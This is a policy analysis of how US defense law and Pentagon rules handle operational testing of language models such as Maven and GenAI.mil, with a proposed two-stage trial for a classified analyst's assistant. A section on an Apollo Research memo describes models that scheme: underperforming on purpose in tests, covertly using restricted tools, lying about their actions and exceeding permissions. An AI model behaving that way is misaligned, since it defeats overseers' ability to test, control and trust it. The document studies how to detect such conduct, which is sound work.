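An independent tester may run a realistic trial and conclude that analysts should not use a system yet. That conclusion can stop deployment if the system can't be deployed before the result is in, and if the person who receives the result is able and willing to refuse. Federal law settles fairly well whether deployment must wait for testing when the system is a missile, but it hardly settles this for language models.

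### The report before full production

A new weapon first goes into low-rate initial production, a small early run that supplies units for the test and proves the assembly line. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon program can't go beyond that run until its initial operational test is complete. The law also bars the department from making its final decision to go beyond it until DOT&E has reported to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees have received the report.

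The law does not require the report to be favourable, so a Secretary could read that a weapon is ineffective and still order full production. Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York because he accepted DOT&E's findings, but the law would have let him proceed. The law guarantees only a delay and a document that members of Congress can quote when the department asks for money.

DOT&E's strongest power is approving the test plan. Because full production must wait for the test, a director who refuses to approve a weak plan can delay the program. The director also decides how many units the program must buy for testing. A program can't meet the testing requirement with an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or its own documents.

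Even a hardware program can deliver many units before full-rate production is approved. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production of the F-35 fighter until March 2024, partly because the final trials had to wait for a simulator. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 of them, all classed as low-rate initial production.

### Software has no production run

Once a language model is running on a classified network, the department can open it to ten people or 100,000 without manufacturing anything. Computing power may limit the number of users, but no obvious moment separates a small early run from full production.

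Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2006, for weapons that reach troops early. If the department decides to put a major program into operational use before the full-production decision, DOT&E must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. This rule fits software much better than one tied to full production, since someone always decides to start using the software. But because the report follows that decision, it can't delay a deployment, though it can support a later withdrawal.

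Both rules cover only major programs, which are generally defense programs above a high spending threshold. The definition excludes any program that the Secretary considers highly sensitive and classified. DOT&E's director may also designate a program as major for operational testing. Maven would be a reasonable candidate. The ceiling on Palantir's contract for it rose from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

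A designation would give DOT&E control of Maven's operational test plan and require a report to Congress. It probably wouldn't make anyone wait for that report, because the required wait comes before a production decision, and Maven will never need one.

Software can have stopping points if its managers create them. The military's electronic health record went to clinics in waves, so when DOT&E reported in 2018 that it was neither effective nor suitable, most clinics did not have it yet and the Pentagon could pause the rollout. A program office could also set a stopping point before a large increase in users, or before an agent first gets permission to send orders as well as draft them, though no general rule requires this.

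### The routes by which models arrive

The department can buy software in several ways, and a model's route largely determines what evidence anyone has to produce.

| Route | What the buyer needs to go ahead | Evidence from ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Major weapon program | A completed operational test and DOT&E's report | Required before full production |
| Software pathway | A usable version within about a year, then regular releases | Users judge its value at least yearly |
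| Middle tier | A prototype that works in an operational setting, or a proven design ready for production | A demonstration, often without DOT&E |
| Prototype agreement | Whatever the agreement defines as success | Only if the agreement calls for it |
| Licence for a cloud service | Security authorisation | Not required |

Congress ordered the software pathway in December 2019 so that programs could release working versions frequently instead of spending years on one large delivery. Software on this pathway doesn't count as a major program unless a senior acquisition official decides it should, so section 4171 doesn't automatically apply. In March 2025 Hegseth made the pathway the preferred way to develop software.

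Its yearly review by users provides some operational evidence, because real users are judging the tool on real work. But their own organisation chose the tool, there is no comparison group, and users can't report errors they didn't notice. The alternative test route that Congress created in December 2025 loosens the rules further for new software programs, because DOT&E can judge their data but can't require a particular trial.

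The middle tier of acquisition is for prototypes and proven designs that a service can field within about five years. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch these programs more closely, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active ones, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E had just lost most of its staff. Some of the programs left off the list are presumably too small to need an outside tester, but if DOT&E chose programs at random, a model that arrived by this route would have about a one in seven chance of being on it.

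The frontier labs mostly began working with the Defense Department through prototype agreements, which are contracts outside the usual federal purchasing rules. In the summer of 2025 the department signed one with each of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, worth up to $200 million apiece. After a successful prototype, the department can give the same company production work without another competition. The agreement defines what counts as success, so a lab could become a regular supplier without a trial involving ordinary analysts.

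Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in September that these agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time to choose a vendor "from months to single-digit days". Defense One reported that on one marketplace, Tradewinds, a vendor's five-minute video satisfies the requirement for competition. A video may be a good way to choose which product to test, as long as the testing then takes place.

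With a licence, there is not even a prototype. Stanley said he would rather license software than own it, and improve the product with the vendor while the licence lasts. Although he did not mention it, the department could refuse to renew an expiring licence without a satisfactory operational test. That would give a test result some force without any change in the law, although refusing would be hard if 100,000 people depended on the product.

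### Permission to connect

A model needs an authority to operate whichever route it takes, and the official who grants that authority can refuse. So in practice, a security reviewer can stop a language model more easily than an operational tester can.

The reviewer is looking for security faults, so a model that invents a source in one summary out of fifty could pass, and a very useful model could fail.

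Announcements often fail to distinguish security accreditation from meeting operational requirements. NATO's version of Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). It had met all the requirements of NATO's operational command and earned full security accreditation for classified networks. The accreditation shows only that the system may connect to those networks. Meeting the requirements comes closer to showing that the system is useful, but how close depends on what the requirements were. A system that displays every allied unit on one map would meet a requirement for a shared map even if officers made no better decisions with it.

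Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg's memorandum of 9 March moved the power to authorise the American Maven system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to Emil Michael's research and engineering office. It also moved the running of the system to a program office inside the department's AI office, which reports to Michael. His organisation now manages Maven, publishes the guidance for its developmental tests and decides whether it may connect.

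Feinberg may have wanted to avoid slow negotiations between agencies during a war. He also sensibly let Michael's office adjust the timetable if any step threatened to interrupt the service. But the arrangement removes an outside check on a system that was growing quickly. A former senior defense official asked DefenseScoop how the department could know, at that pace, that Maven was as secure as it should be.

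Feinberg wrote that making Maven a program of record would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". That status probably helps, but it is harder to establish which standards apply to Maven's language models.

### A manual that leaves out language models

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI for every acquisition route and for programs under special access controls. But it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". DOT&E, whose director approved the manual in December 2024, plans to add these types when test procedures for them mature.

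The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "truck" or "tank". It would therefore cover Maven software that learned to spot vehicles this way, but not the language model that summarises reports about them.

In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual with its original date and no changes. DOT&E promised in its March annual report to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals, so a new edition may come. For now, the department is putting new frontier models into service while its main manual for testing AI with users excludes such models.

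This is a pity, because much of the manual would suit language models well. Testers must keep a separate set of test data that the developer never sees and that shares no items with the training data. It has to contain unfamiliar cases and should allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also examine whether users can predict the system's behavior, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected.

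The program manager must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs another test, and testers must support ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. Test plans must also account for hallucinations, which are best known in language models and which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

Other requirements would be harder to transfer. The manual tells testers to seek contract terms that give them the developer's training data and the model's internal numbers. Frontier labs guard both closely, and a department that insisted on getting them might lose some bidders. Testers also can't confirm that a question is new to a model trained on much of the public internet, unless they write it themselves or build it from classified documents.

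Despite the exclusion, language models are still subject to operational testing. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* explains that a broader instruction, 5000.98, covers every system the department acquires through its standard routes. A companion manual deals with software. A team testing Maven would have rules about planning, independence and reporting, but no approved method for testing the new part of the system.

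Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to form a team to assess AI models and to write a common framework for doing so by June 2027. With a common framework, an Army unit could reuse a Navy assessment. But the department's AI chief leads the team, so the assessments will come from the side that buys and promotes the models, and they can't replace DOT&E's opinion.

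### The oversight lists

DOT&E follows only the programs on its oversight list closely. Its public list of 26 February 2026 names neither Maven nor GenAI.mil.

Someone at DOT&E may still have been watching them. A public extract can't show classified entries, and a program may be part of a larger one with a different name. The list may also lag behind decisions. DOT&E wrote that it had removed the "GPS Enterprise" from oversight in July 2025, but an entry with that name was still on the list seven months later.

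DOT&E is evidently willing to evaluate command software, even though such software isn't made in a factory. The chapter on department-wide programs in its annual report for fiscal 2025 covers the Global Command and Control System, an older set of command software, along with the health record and several security systems. The chapter has no entry for Maven, although Stanley said that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

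Maven's status may explain the gap. DOT&E dropped the GPS entry because it was not specific to programs of record, and Maven was not yet one either. By the same reasoning, DOT&E should have looked at Maven again once it became a program of record, which Feinberg had ordered for the end of September 2026.

The public can't easily find out whether that happened. On 26 July, DOT&E's *Publications* page still linked to a public list dated 14 May, more than four months before Feinberg's deadline. It also linked to a list dated 2 July that only people with a department identity card could open. By 9 August, DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) linked only to the card-only version.

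Members of Congress can ask DOT&E to add a program, and it has usually agreed, but that may not last. Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead DOT&E, told a Senate hearing she would consider every suggestion but did not promise to accept them all, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. An independent director should be free to refuse, and a small office can't take on everything. But a senator who wanted an operational test of Maven would need either the director's agreement or a new law.

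### The argument from speed

Hegseth set out a considered reason for moving faster than the department's test rules in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The strategy's best-known requirement is a 30-day deadline for putting new models into use, which he made a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.

He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to security authorisation, contracting and hiring. Michael's office was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in statute. The department would measure success through "continuous field experimentation", which means giving AI to operators, collecting their feedback within days and releasing updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

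Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. He presumably meant whether a model pursues the goals people intended, though he could have meant agreement among offices.

His argument seems to run as follows:

1. AI will go a long way towards deciding which armed forces have the advantage over the next decade, and rivals are racing to use it.
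2. The advantage will go to whoever fields AI, learns from it and improves it fastest.
3. Testing and other approvals slow this down by more than they are worth.
4. Users will reveal a model's faults in the field, and developers can fix them quickly.
5. So the department should field new models at once and waive whatever stands in the way.

There is a good case for fielding models quickly. A commander who once waited hours for satellite images now waits minutes, and a year of testing would have delayed that improvement during a war. Old methods also have faults, which nobody tests for because everyone is used to them. Stanley made this point in September when he called the way the department had always worked "the most risky course of action". He may be right, and an operational test comparing the old and new methods would be a good way to find out.

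The argument is weakest where it treats testing as the opposite of learning. Hegseth wants the department to "weaponize learning speed", but people learn from field use only if somebody records what the system did and checks whether it was right. The department might learn more from a two-week trial with 50 analysts than from six months of unexamined use by 50,000. The 2011 review of late programs also offers little support for the idea that testing causes most delays.

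How much a test is worth depends heavily on how soon users would have found the fault without it. Suppose a test delays a tool by *T* days, and each day of use is worth *b*. Suppose also that there is a probability *q* that the test finds a serious fault, which would otherwise have done harm *h* a day for *t* days before someone noticed and fixed it. The test is worth the wait if

*q* × *h* × *t* > *b* × *T*.

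Suppose a 30-day test has a one in five chance of finding such a fault. If a day of the fault does as much harm as a day of the tool does good, the test is worth the delay only if the fault would have lasted more than 150 days. If a day of the fault is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 15 days. These numbers are invented, but they show that Hegseth's argument depends on faults doing little harm or users noticing them quickly.

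For much of the work on GenAI.mil, they are probably both. If a model fills in a travel form wrongly, a clerk sends the form back the same week. But an analyst may never learn that an intelligence summary was wrong, and the developer can't see the summary at all. An update can't undo a strike on the wrong building, and even a quick repair may come too late, as it did at Dhahran. A sensible version of the strategy would keep the 30-day target for work that people can easily check and correct, and require a trial with users before a new model helps to choose targets.

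The strategy's measures of success make this harder to do. Hegseth told the AI office to track how fast it deploys systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and said that future funding should depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Usage figures do not count errors. Harper reported that the number of Maven users doubled in nine months. If use per person and the error rate stayed the same, Maven would now produce twice as many errors, but the rise in usage would still count as success.

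Usage is some evidence of value, since people have reasons for choosing a tool. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing because people like it. But people may also like a tool because it gives confident answers and saves them from opening many documents. Mission impact is a much better measure, if the AI office defines it well. Counting how often staff picked the right target, for example, would require something close to an operational test. In the strategy, Hegseth ordered only one benchmark of the models themselves, for "objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning.

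The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so it cannot waive the operational test that section 4171 requires for a missile. But section 4171 usually doesn't cover a language model. Most of the rules that would require testing one with users are in the department's own instructions and manuals, which the board could waive. DOT&E might resist, but only if it was already overseeing the program. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers, so a program could lose its operational test without anyone outside the department knowing.

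### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies are mostly outside these rules. Section 4171 applies to defense programs, and the CIA is not part of the Defense Department. No similar law requires the CIA to wait for an outside tester's report to Congress before giving its analysts an AI "co-worker." The NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office are part of the Defense Department, but much of their money comes from a separate intelligence budget, and many of their projects could qualify for the exemption for highly sensitive programs.

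The agencies' common policy on AI is Intelligence Community Directive 505, and they plan a standard for AI assurance to go with it. With a shared standard, if the NSA wrote an assurance case for a model, the CIA could see which parts applied to its own analysts and test only the rest. However, the Director of National Intelligence issues such directives and can change or withdraw them, while a weapon program's duty to report comes from Congress.

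Each agency would still do most of its own testing, as the National Reconnaissance Office already does. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can demand the results, but they usually get involved after a system is in use. Maven's move out of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency may have brought it closer to independent testing in one respect, since it is now an ordinary defense program that DOT&E could add to its oversight list.

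### Who can read the reports

DOT&E can't block a weapon by itself, so its influence depends on who reads its reports. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that on 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". An official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

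The worry has some basis, because a language model can collect remarks about a radar and its software from different years' reports much faster than a person can. But security officials had already cleared each report for release, and foreign governments have had years to copy them. Hiding the links also did little to hide the reports. Defense News wrote that readers now needed a department identity card, but POGO found on 17 August that anyone who knew a file's address could still open it without one. POGO has since posted copies of the reports on its own site.

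The removal may also be illegal. POGO cites one law that requires an unclassified annual report with no distribution controls, and another that requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website. A security policy can't override either law. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for an explanation by 26 August. In a letter dated 12 August, Senator Warren's office (2026) also complained that the department had never produced an analysis to justify cutting DOT&E.

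Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told a reporter that Congress would have much less information without the reports. His claim is too strong when applied to the links, because the defense committees still get their own copies. Other members of Congress may have relied on the website, however.

The department is also publishing less about its AI programs. Experts told Vincent in November that the renamed AI office should share more with the public, as its predecessor had done. When DefenseScoop asked about Maven's move to a program of record, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, and Palantir referred the questions to the Pentagon. DOT&E should send Congress its next annual report in early 2027, covering the year in which Maven's number of users doubled and its language models changed.

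## A two-stage test for a classified analyst's assistant

Federal law seldom requires anyone to test a language model with working analysts before those analysts rely on it, but a program office could choose to. The fullest published plan for testing frontier models in classified work is an October 2025 memorandum by Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research. They wrote it to influence guidance that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had ordered from the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Commerce Department's standards institute. The order of its steps is sound, but it concentrates on how models behave, so the plan also needs a trial with analysts.

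### The Apollo proposal

Pistillo and Stix worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and hides this. They want testers to look for eight forms of it, including deliberate underperformance in tests, covert use of a restricted tool and lying about its own actions. They compare this to a background check, because no existing test can establish that a model is reliable and testers can only look for signs that it isn't. They would also test whether the safeguards around a model limit the harm it could do.

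It makes sense to check for scheming before an agent gets access to secrets, though Apollo runs these tests and would benefit if agencies required them. But an ordinary mistake, such as a summary that leaves out an important report, is much more likely than scheming to mislead an analyst.

Under the proposal, a model would enter operational testing only after doing well in developmental testing. Testers would then repeat the same evaluations in realistic settings, where the model has an opportunity and a reason to misbehave. This is a good sequence, but much of the second step would still count as developmental testing, because testers would watch the model rather than the analysts and the recommendations do not require a separate organisation to run it.

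Operational testing would begin with unclassified information, few permissions and low-stakes work such as document automation, then move gradually to more serious work. An early failure would do little damage, and the model would have no secrets to leak. However, success at document automation is weak evidence that a model can analyse intelligence. A better way to lower the stakes is to test the assistant on intelligence analysis using unclassified documents. For example, analysts could use it to study a foreign port from news reports and commercial satellite images before giving it secret reports about the same port.

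When something worrying happens in operational testing, Pistillo and Stix would "remand" it to developmental testing. Testers would save the conversation and run thousands of simulated continuations to see what the model might have done next. This is an efficient way to learn from a rare event, but a program could alternate between operational and developmental testing until the model passes by luck. Suppose the plan allows no breaches of permissions in 1,000 runs. A model that commits a breach in 0.3% of runs would pass about 5% of the time. With three attempts and no real repair between them, its chance of passing at least once would be about 14%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new test material for each one.

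The agency would set acceptable failure rates before testing and write them into the test master plan. Pistillo and Stix offer a template that sets the maximum number of failures testers may find in a given number of tests and hours of effort, and specifies the testers' experience and access to the model. These details matter because finding only two failures is not reassuring if the testers made little effort to find more. The limits would also depend on the circumstances, since misconduct would be less alarming if testers had pushed the model towards a bad goal.

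For some uses, such as warfighting, the acceptable failure rate could be 0%. No finite number of tests can show that a failure rate is zero, so in practice the standard would have to be no failures in the planned tests. This standard can reject good systems. For example, a model that commits a breach once in 1,000 runs would fail a 1,000-run test about 63% of the time.

Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet identify a precise threshold for scheming, and they would treat the acceptable rate as a spectrum. But a spectrum leaves room for the arguments that a test master plan is supposed to settle in advance. It would be better to set two limits on the rate. A system below the lower limit moves on, one above the upper limit stops, and one in between gets a further test of a size already fixed in the plan.

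Until the new guidance arrives, Pistillo and Stix would write the failure rates into prototype agreements as success metrics, and the department would refuse a follow-on production contract to a lab whose model didn't meet those metrics. This is their most practical idea, because it needs no new law and gives the lab a financial reason to fix faults. Its main weakness is that the official who decides whether the prototype succeeded works for the department that wants the product. The prototype model will also probably be out of date by the time production begins, so the contract should apply the same conditions to every later version. Outsiders can't tell whether any current agreement has such terms, and Senator Warren complained in July that even Congress had almost no detail.

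Congress has since required part of this for the intelligence agencies. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* reproduces a provision requiring the agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, as well as standards for secure computers on which agencies can test models before buying them. Another provision, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires the head of each agency to track how well its AI performs. Neither provision requires an agency to compare analysts who have a tool with analysts who don't. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that in March ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards, mainly to speed up adoption.

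### Stage one, on an invented country

Suppose a defense intelligence centre with 300 analysts wants an assistant on JWICS, the top secret network, to search and summarise reports and draft assessments. An integrator will build the assistant on a commercial frontier model. The centre and the numbers that follow are illustrative.

The program office and an operational test agency first agree on a test master plan that lists the three uses, the thresholds for each stage and the number of attempts allowed. Security review should start at the same time. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that permission to operate on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer.

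Four groups carry out stage one. The lab hands over its test results and a list of known weaknesses. The integrator checks that the search tool, user permissions and links to sources work. Government testers who report to the program office repeat the most important checks. Specialists from CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation group, examine how the model behaves as an agent. Nearly all of this work happens on an unclassified network, so people without clearances can take part and the lab can see the failures.

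The test material is 300 dossiers about an invented country. Each contains about 40 reports full of abbreviations, duplicates and poor scans, along with a late correction and one report that contradicts the rest. Former analysts write or edit the reports, because a language model working alone would probably make them too tidy. Because the events are invented, the writers can prepare an answer key, and the model being tested can't have seen the material in training.

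The lab and the integrator receive 200 dossiers to find and repair faults, while the testers keep the other 100 to themselves. The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI excludes generative AI, but it requires the same division and calls for a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data.

To move on, the assistant must do the following with the withheld dossiers:

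- find at least 90% of the reports that the answer key marks as important
- mention the contradictory report in at least 85 of 100 summaries
- give a source that supports the claim for at least 98% of its factual claims
- stay within the user's permissions in 1,000 runs as an agent.

If the model exceeds its permissions once or twice, the integrator may repair it and try once more on new dossiers. Three or more breaches lead to outright rejection. A model that commits a breach once in 1,000 runs on average would then have about an 8% chance of outright rejection, compared with 63% under the rule that allows no breaches. A model that commits breaches five times as often would have about an 88% chance.

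These thresholds are deliberately modest because stage one is meant to keep a poor system from wasting analysts' time. Even an excellent score would not be enough to put the assistant into service.

### Stage two, with and without the assistant

The integrator now installs the assistant on the classified network and checks that everything still works with real documents. The operational test agency then freezes that version and takes over testing.

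The agency runs a crossover trial, in which every analyst works both with and without the assistant. Comparing each analyst with themselves largely cancels out differences in skill. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used this design with eight pathologists, who reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. An analyst would probably remember an intelligence case for longer than four weeks, so the agency uses matched pairs of different cases instead.

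There are 16 cases, in eight pairs matched for length, subject and difficulty. Each of 32 analysts works through four pairs, using the assistant for one case in each pair and the centre's existing software for the other. Half the analysts begin with their four assisted cases and half with their four unassisted ones. The agency also varies which case in a pair gets the assistant, so that an unusually hard case doesn't count against only one way of working. This produces 256 assessments, 128 with the assistant and 128 without.

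The number of cases is similar to earlier practice. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, planned independent tests for its REASON program, whose tools suggest evidence and point out weak reasoning as an analyst writes. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the test team was to check whether the tools helped analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. GovCon Wire reported that each testing cycle was to have about 20 problems.

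The 32 analysts come from the ordinary duty roster, take the normal training course, and then practise for a month on the unclassified version, using public information. During the trial they have their usual deadlines and interruptions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found in an experiment that time pressure did not make pathology experts follow wrong AI advice more often, but did make the resulting errors larger. Analysts also submit their work to a supervisor under their own names, because the tendency to trust automation seems to vary with accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

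### Choosing the cases

The cases are real questions that the centre has closed and whose outcomes are now known, such as whether a fleet was about to leave port. The agency picks events from after the end of the model's training data, preferably ones whose outcomes never became public. Testers ask the model each question ten times without any documents, and if it names the right outcome more often than an outsider would guess, they drop the case. They also ask whether the vendor trained this version further on government data, because that data could include the case files.

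The database is a more likely source of leaks. A search may return a later report that reveals the outcome, so testers build a separate copy containing only what analysts had at the time. They also exclude anyone who worked on the original question. They could disguise the country's name, but analysts then couldn't use the background knowledge they normally rely on.

Half the cases contain false reports, which testers plant only in the separate copy so that nobody can mistake them for real intelligence. In these cases, several reports that look independent come from one invented source, and a single true report contradicts them. A careful analyst can discover that the false reports share a source. The pattern is based on a real case described in IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), in which nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons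 facilities came from one fabricator, code-named Curveball, and officials discounted or ignored the evidence against it.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested 14 models, most of them now old, and found that someone could shift their beliefs using only true evidence. Two of the cases without false reports should therefore contain a misleading selection of true reports.

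Testers could also plant errors in the assistant's own answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that did this and measured how much of the false information reached people's final work. Analysts in the main trial would no longer be using the real assistant if its answers were altered, so the agency can run this as a short exercise afterwards.

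### Grading

Graders from another centre mark the assessments without knowing who wrote them or whether the writer had the assistant. Language models have a recognisable style, so staff first put every assessment into the same format. Graders also guess which assessments were written with the assistant. If they are right much more than half the time, the grading wasn't really blind, and the agency has to report that.

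Three people grade each assessment because experienced readers often disagree about the quality of reasoning. If *r* is the correlation between two graders' marks, the reliability of an average of *k* graders is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.4, one grader's marks have a reliability of 0.4, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.67.

Each case has ten key reports that a good assessment should consider, and the graders count how many the analyst missed. They also count unsupported claims, meaning statements of fact that the cited source doesn't back up. The network records the time taken.

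Misplaced confidence is harder to measure. The analyst gives a main judgment and rates their confidence in it as low, moderate or high. The graders record misplaced confidence if the analyst had high confidence in a wrong judgment and the documents available at the time did not justify that confidence. An analyst who reasoned well from those documents but turned out to be wrong is therefore not marked down.

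The agency also runs the assistant alone on all 16 cases, which takes only computing time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but took longer and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. A program office should know whether its analysts improve the assistant's work or make it worse, and shouldn't assume that the assistant saves time.

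### The results and the decision

Suppose the trial produces these invented results.

| Measure | Without assistant | With assistant | Limit set in advance | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key reports missed | 31% | 22% | At least 5 points lower | Yes |
| Unsupported claims per assessment | 0.8 | 1.0 | At most 0.3 higher | Yes |
| Average time | 215 minutes | 161 minutes | At least 15% less | Yes |
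| Assessments that relied on a planted report | 10 of 64 | 21 of 64 | At most 5 points higher | No |
| Assessments with misplaced confidence | 8 of 128 | 22 of 128 | At most 3 points higher | No |

Analysts with the assistant worked 25% faster and overlooked less, but they were more easily deceived and more often confidently wrong. Misplaced confidence rose by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19, calculated as if all the assessments were independent. A proper analysis would account for similarities between assessments by the same analyst or of the same case, which could widen the interval.

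This comparison depends on the unassisted results. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists using AI agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis 93 times, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without it. Likewise, the assistant can't account for all 21 assessments that relied on a planted report, because ten assessments written without it also relied on one.

Planted reports are also far more common in the trial than expected in ordinary work, so the agency analyzes cases with and without them separately. In cases with planted reports, misplaced confidence rose from 5 of 64 assessments without the assistant to 15 of 64 with it. In the other cases it rose from 3 of 64 to 7 of 64, which could easily be chance. If one real question in 20 involved this kind of deception, the estimated overall rate would be about 4.8% without the assistant and 11.6% with it. That rise is still larger than the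 plan allows, but the estimate depends heavily on the small counts from the cases without planted reports.

The agency also compares the two ways of working using only the first half of the trial, before any analyst switched. The pathology researchers made a similar check and found nearly the same benefit from AI as in their full trial. If the first-half result differs greatly from the full result in this trial, habits from the first half probably carried over into the second.

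If the logs show that in 17 of the 22 assisted assessments with misplaced confidence, the analyst had started from the assistant's draft, the centre's head of analysis should refuse to deploy the assistant in its present form. The integrator could change it to make analysts record their own judgment before they see a draft. This need not lose the benefits, since another trial described in *AI Consilium* found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. The centre could instead switch drafting off and keep only search and summaries. Either version needs a smaller trial on new cases, because this one tested the three functions together and can't show how well two of them would work without the third.

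An official would have approved the assistant after seeing only the first three rows of the table, but might have abandoned it after seeing only the last two, even though it helps analysts find evidence.

### After approval

Suppose the revised assistant passes, and 50 analysts begin using it before everyone else does. Richard and colleagues call the decision to field an agent "a continuing act", because some of the evidence can only come from use. The test master plan should therefore cover the period after approval.

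Each month a reviewer picks 20 finished assessments at random, and another analyst checks them against the original documents. If the trial found serious errors in 5% of assessments, three months of reviews should find about three in 60. The plan could require a new test if reviewers find eight or more. If the error rate had not changed, that would happen in only about 1% of quarters. If the rate had tripled, reviewers would find at least eight within a quarter about 70% of the time, but if it had only doubled, they would do so about 25% of the time. A larger sample would detect smaller changes but take more of the analysts' time.

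When reviewers find a fault, the developer may receive the model version, the kind of task, a description of the fault, and a dossier, set in the invented country, that reproduces it. The original question, the identity of the real country and the sources stay on the classified network. Staff can write the dossier fairly quickly because they already have 300 to adapt.

A new version from the same vendor only has to repeat stage one and then go to 50 analysts for two weeks. A new vendor, or a new capability such as sending messages to other units, requires another crossover trial. A bad quarter in the sampled reviews also requires one, unless the cause is obvious and fixable. The approval expires after six months unless an official renews it based on these results.

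That official should be named and have the authority to withdraw the assistant without the program office's consent. At this centre, the head of analysis is a better choice than the agency's chief AI officer, because the head of analysis already answers for the quality of the centre's assessments. ODNI's *ICD 505* makes chief AI officers responsible for overseeing their agencies' work on AI, but their job also includes helping the agency adopt AI, which could conflict with having to withdraw the assistant. An official who keeps the assistant running after a trigger should have to write down why.

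The centre should switch the assistant off for a day every few months to check whether analysts can work without it. If they can't finish the day's work, the official with the authority to withdraw the assistant can't realistically use it, and the centre needs to restore its older methods or train people to use them again.

### Could anyone run this trial?

The most common practical objection will probably be that analysts are too busy. Each of the 32 needs about a week for one day of training and eight half-day cases, or 1,280 hours in total. Grading the 256 assessments three times at 40 minutes each takes another 512 hours. If the approved assistant saved 54 minutes per assessment, as the first version did, the centre would recover this time after about 2,000 assessments. The objection is much stronger in a crisis, when the centre most wants the assistant but can least spare 32 people,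 so it should run the trial before one starts.

The trial would also take about six weeks, including grading, so it can't meet the department's 30-day deadline for new models. Courtney has proposed a 15-day review for intelligence analysis aids, but that review requires another service to have already certified the model, so somebody still has to run the first full test. The centre's trial could be that test, and later updates from the same vendor would need only the shorter checks.

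Cleared testers are scarcer than analysts. Stage one helps by using unclassified material for most of the technical work, so that a lab's engineers or university researchers can do it. Sharing results would help more. If ten intelligence centres plan to use the same assistant, one good trial and nine short local checks would need far fewer people than ten trials. But Courtney found that the services set their own standards of evidence and have no duty to accept, or even review, one another's results. Even with sharing, the shortage will last for years. Few people understand frontier models, intelligence analysis and experimental design and also have the right clearance, and DOT&E, with about 45 staff, can't closely follow many such trials.

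The test data would itself become sensitive. The dossiers about the invented country are harmless at first, but once they reproduce real failures, an adversary could use a collection of them to learn how to mislead American analysts. The results of the crossover trial are more sensitive still, because they show which kinds of false report worked. The agency can keep the material on the classified network, limit who can see the full set and store the answer keys separately. It also has to retire cases after use, since 32 analysts will know them and the vendor may have learned about them. Writing new cases every time is expensive, but under the Department of Defense's manual the independent test data is already expected to grow. Even with these precautions, secrecy will make it harder for outsiders to check whether the trial was fair.

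The hardest objection is that intelligence analysts often never learn the right answer. One response is to use invented problems. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes a set that IARPA developed, in which each problem contains all the information needed to solve it and there is a standard for judging the solution. The dossiers in stage one work the same way. But IARPA has also asked researchers for ways to measure the quality of reasoning when the truth "may never be known", and said it was less interested in artificial problems.

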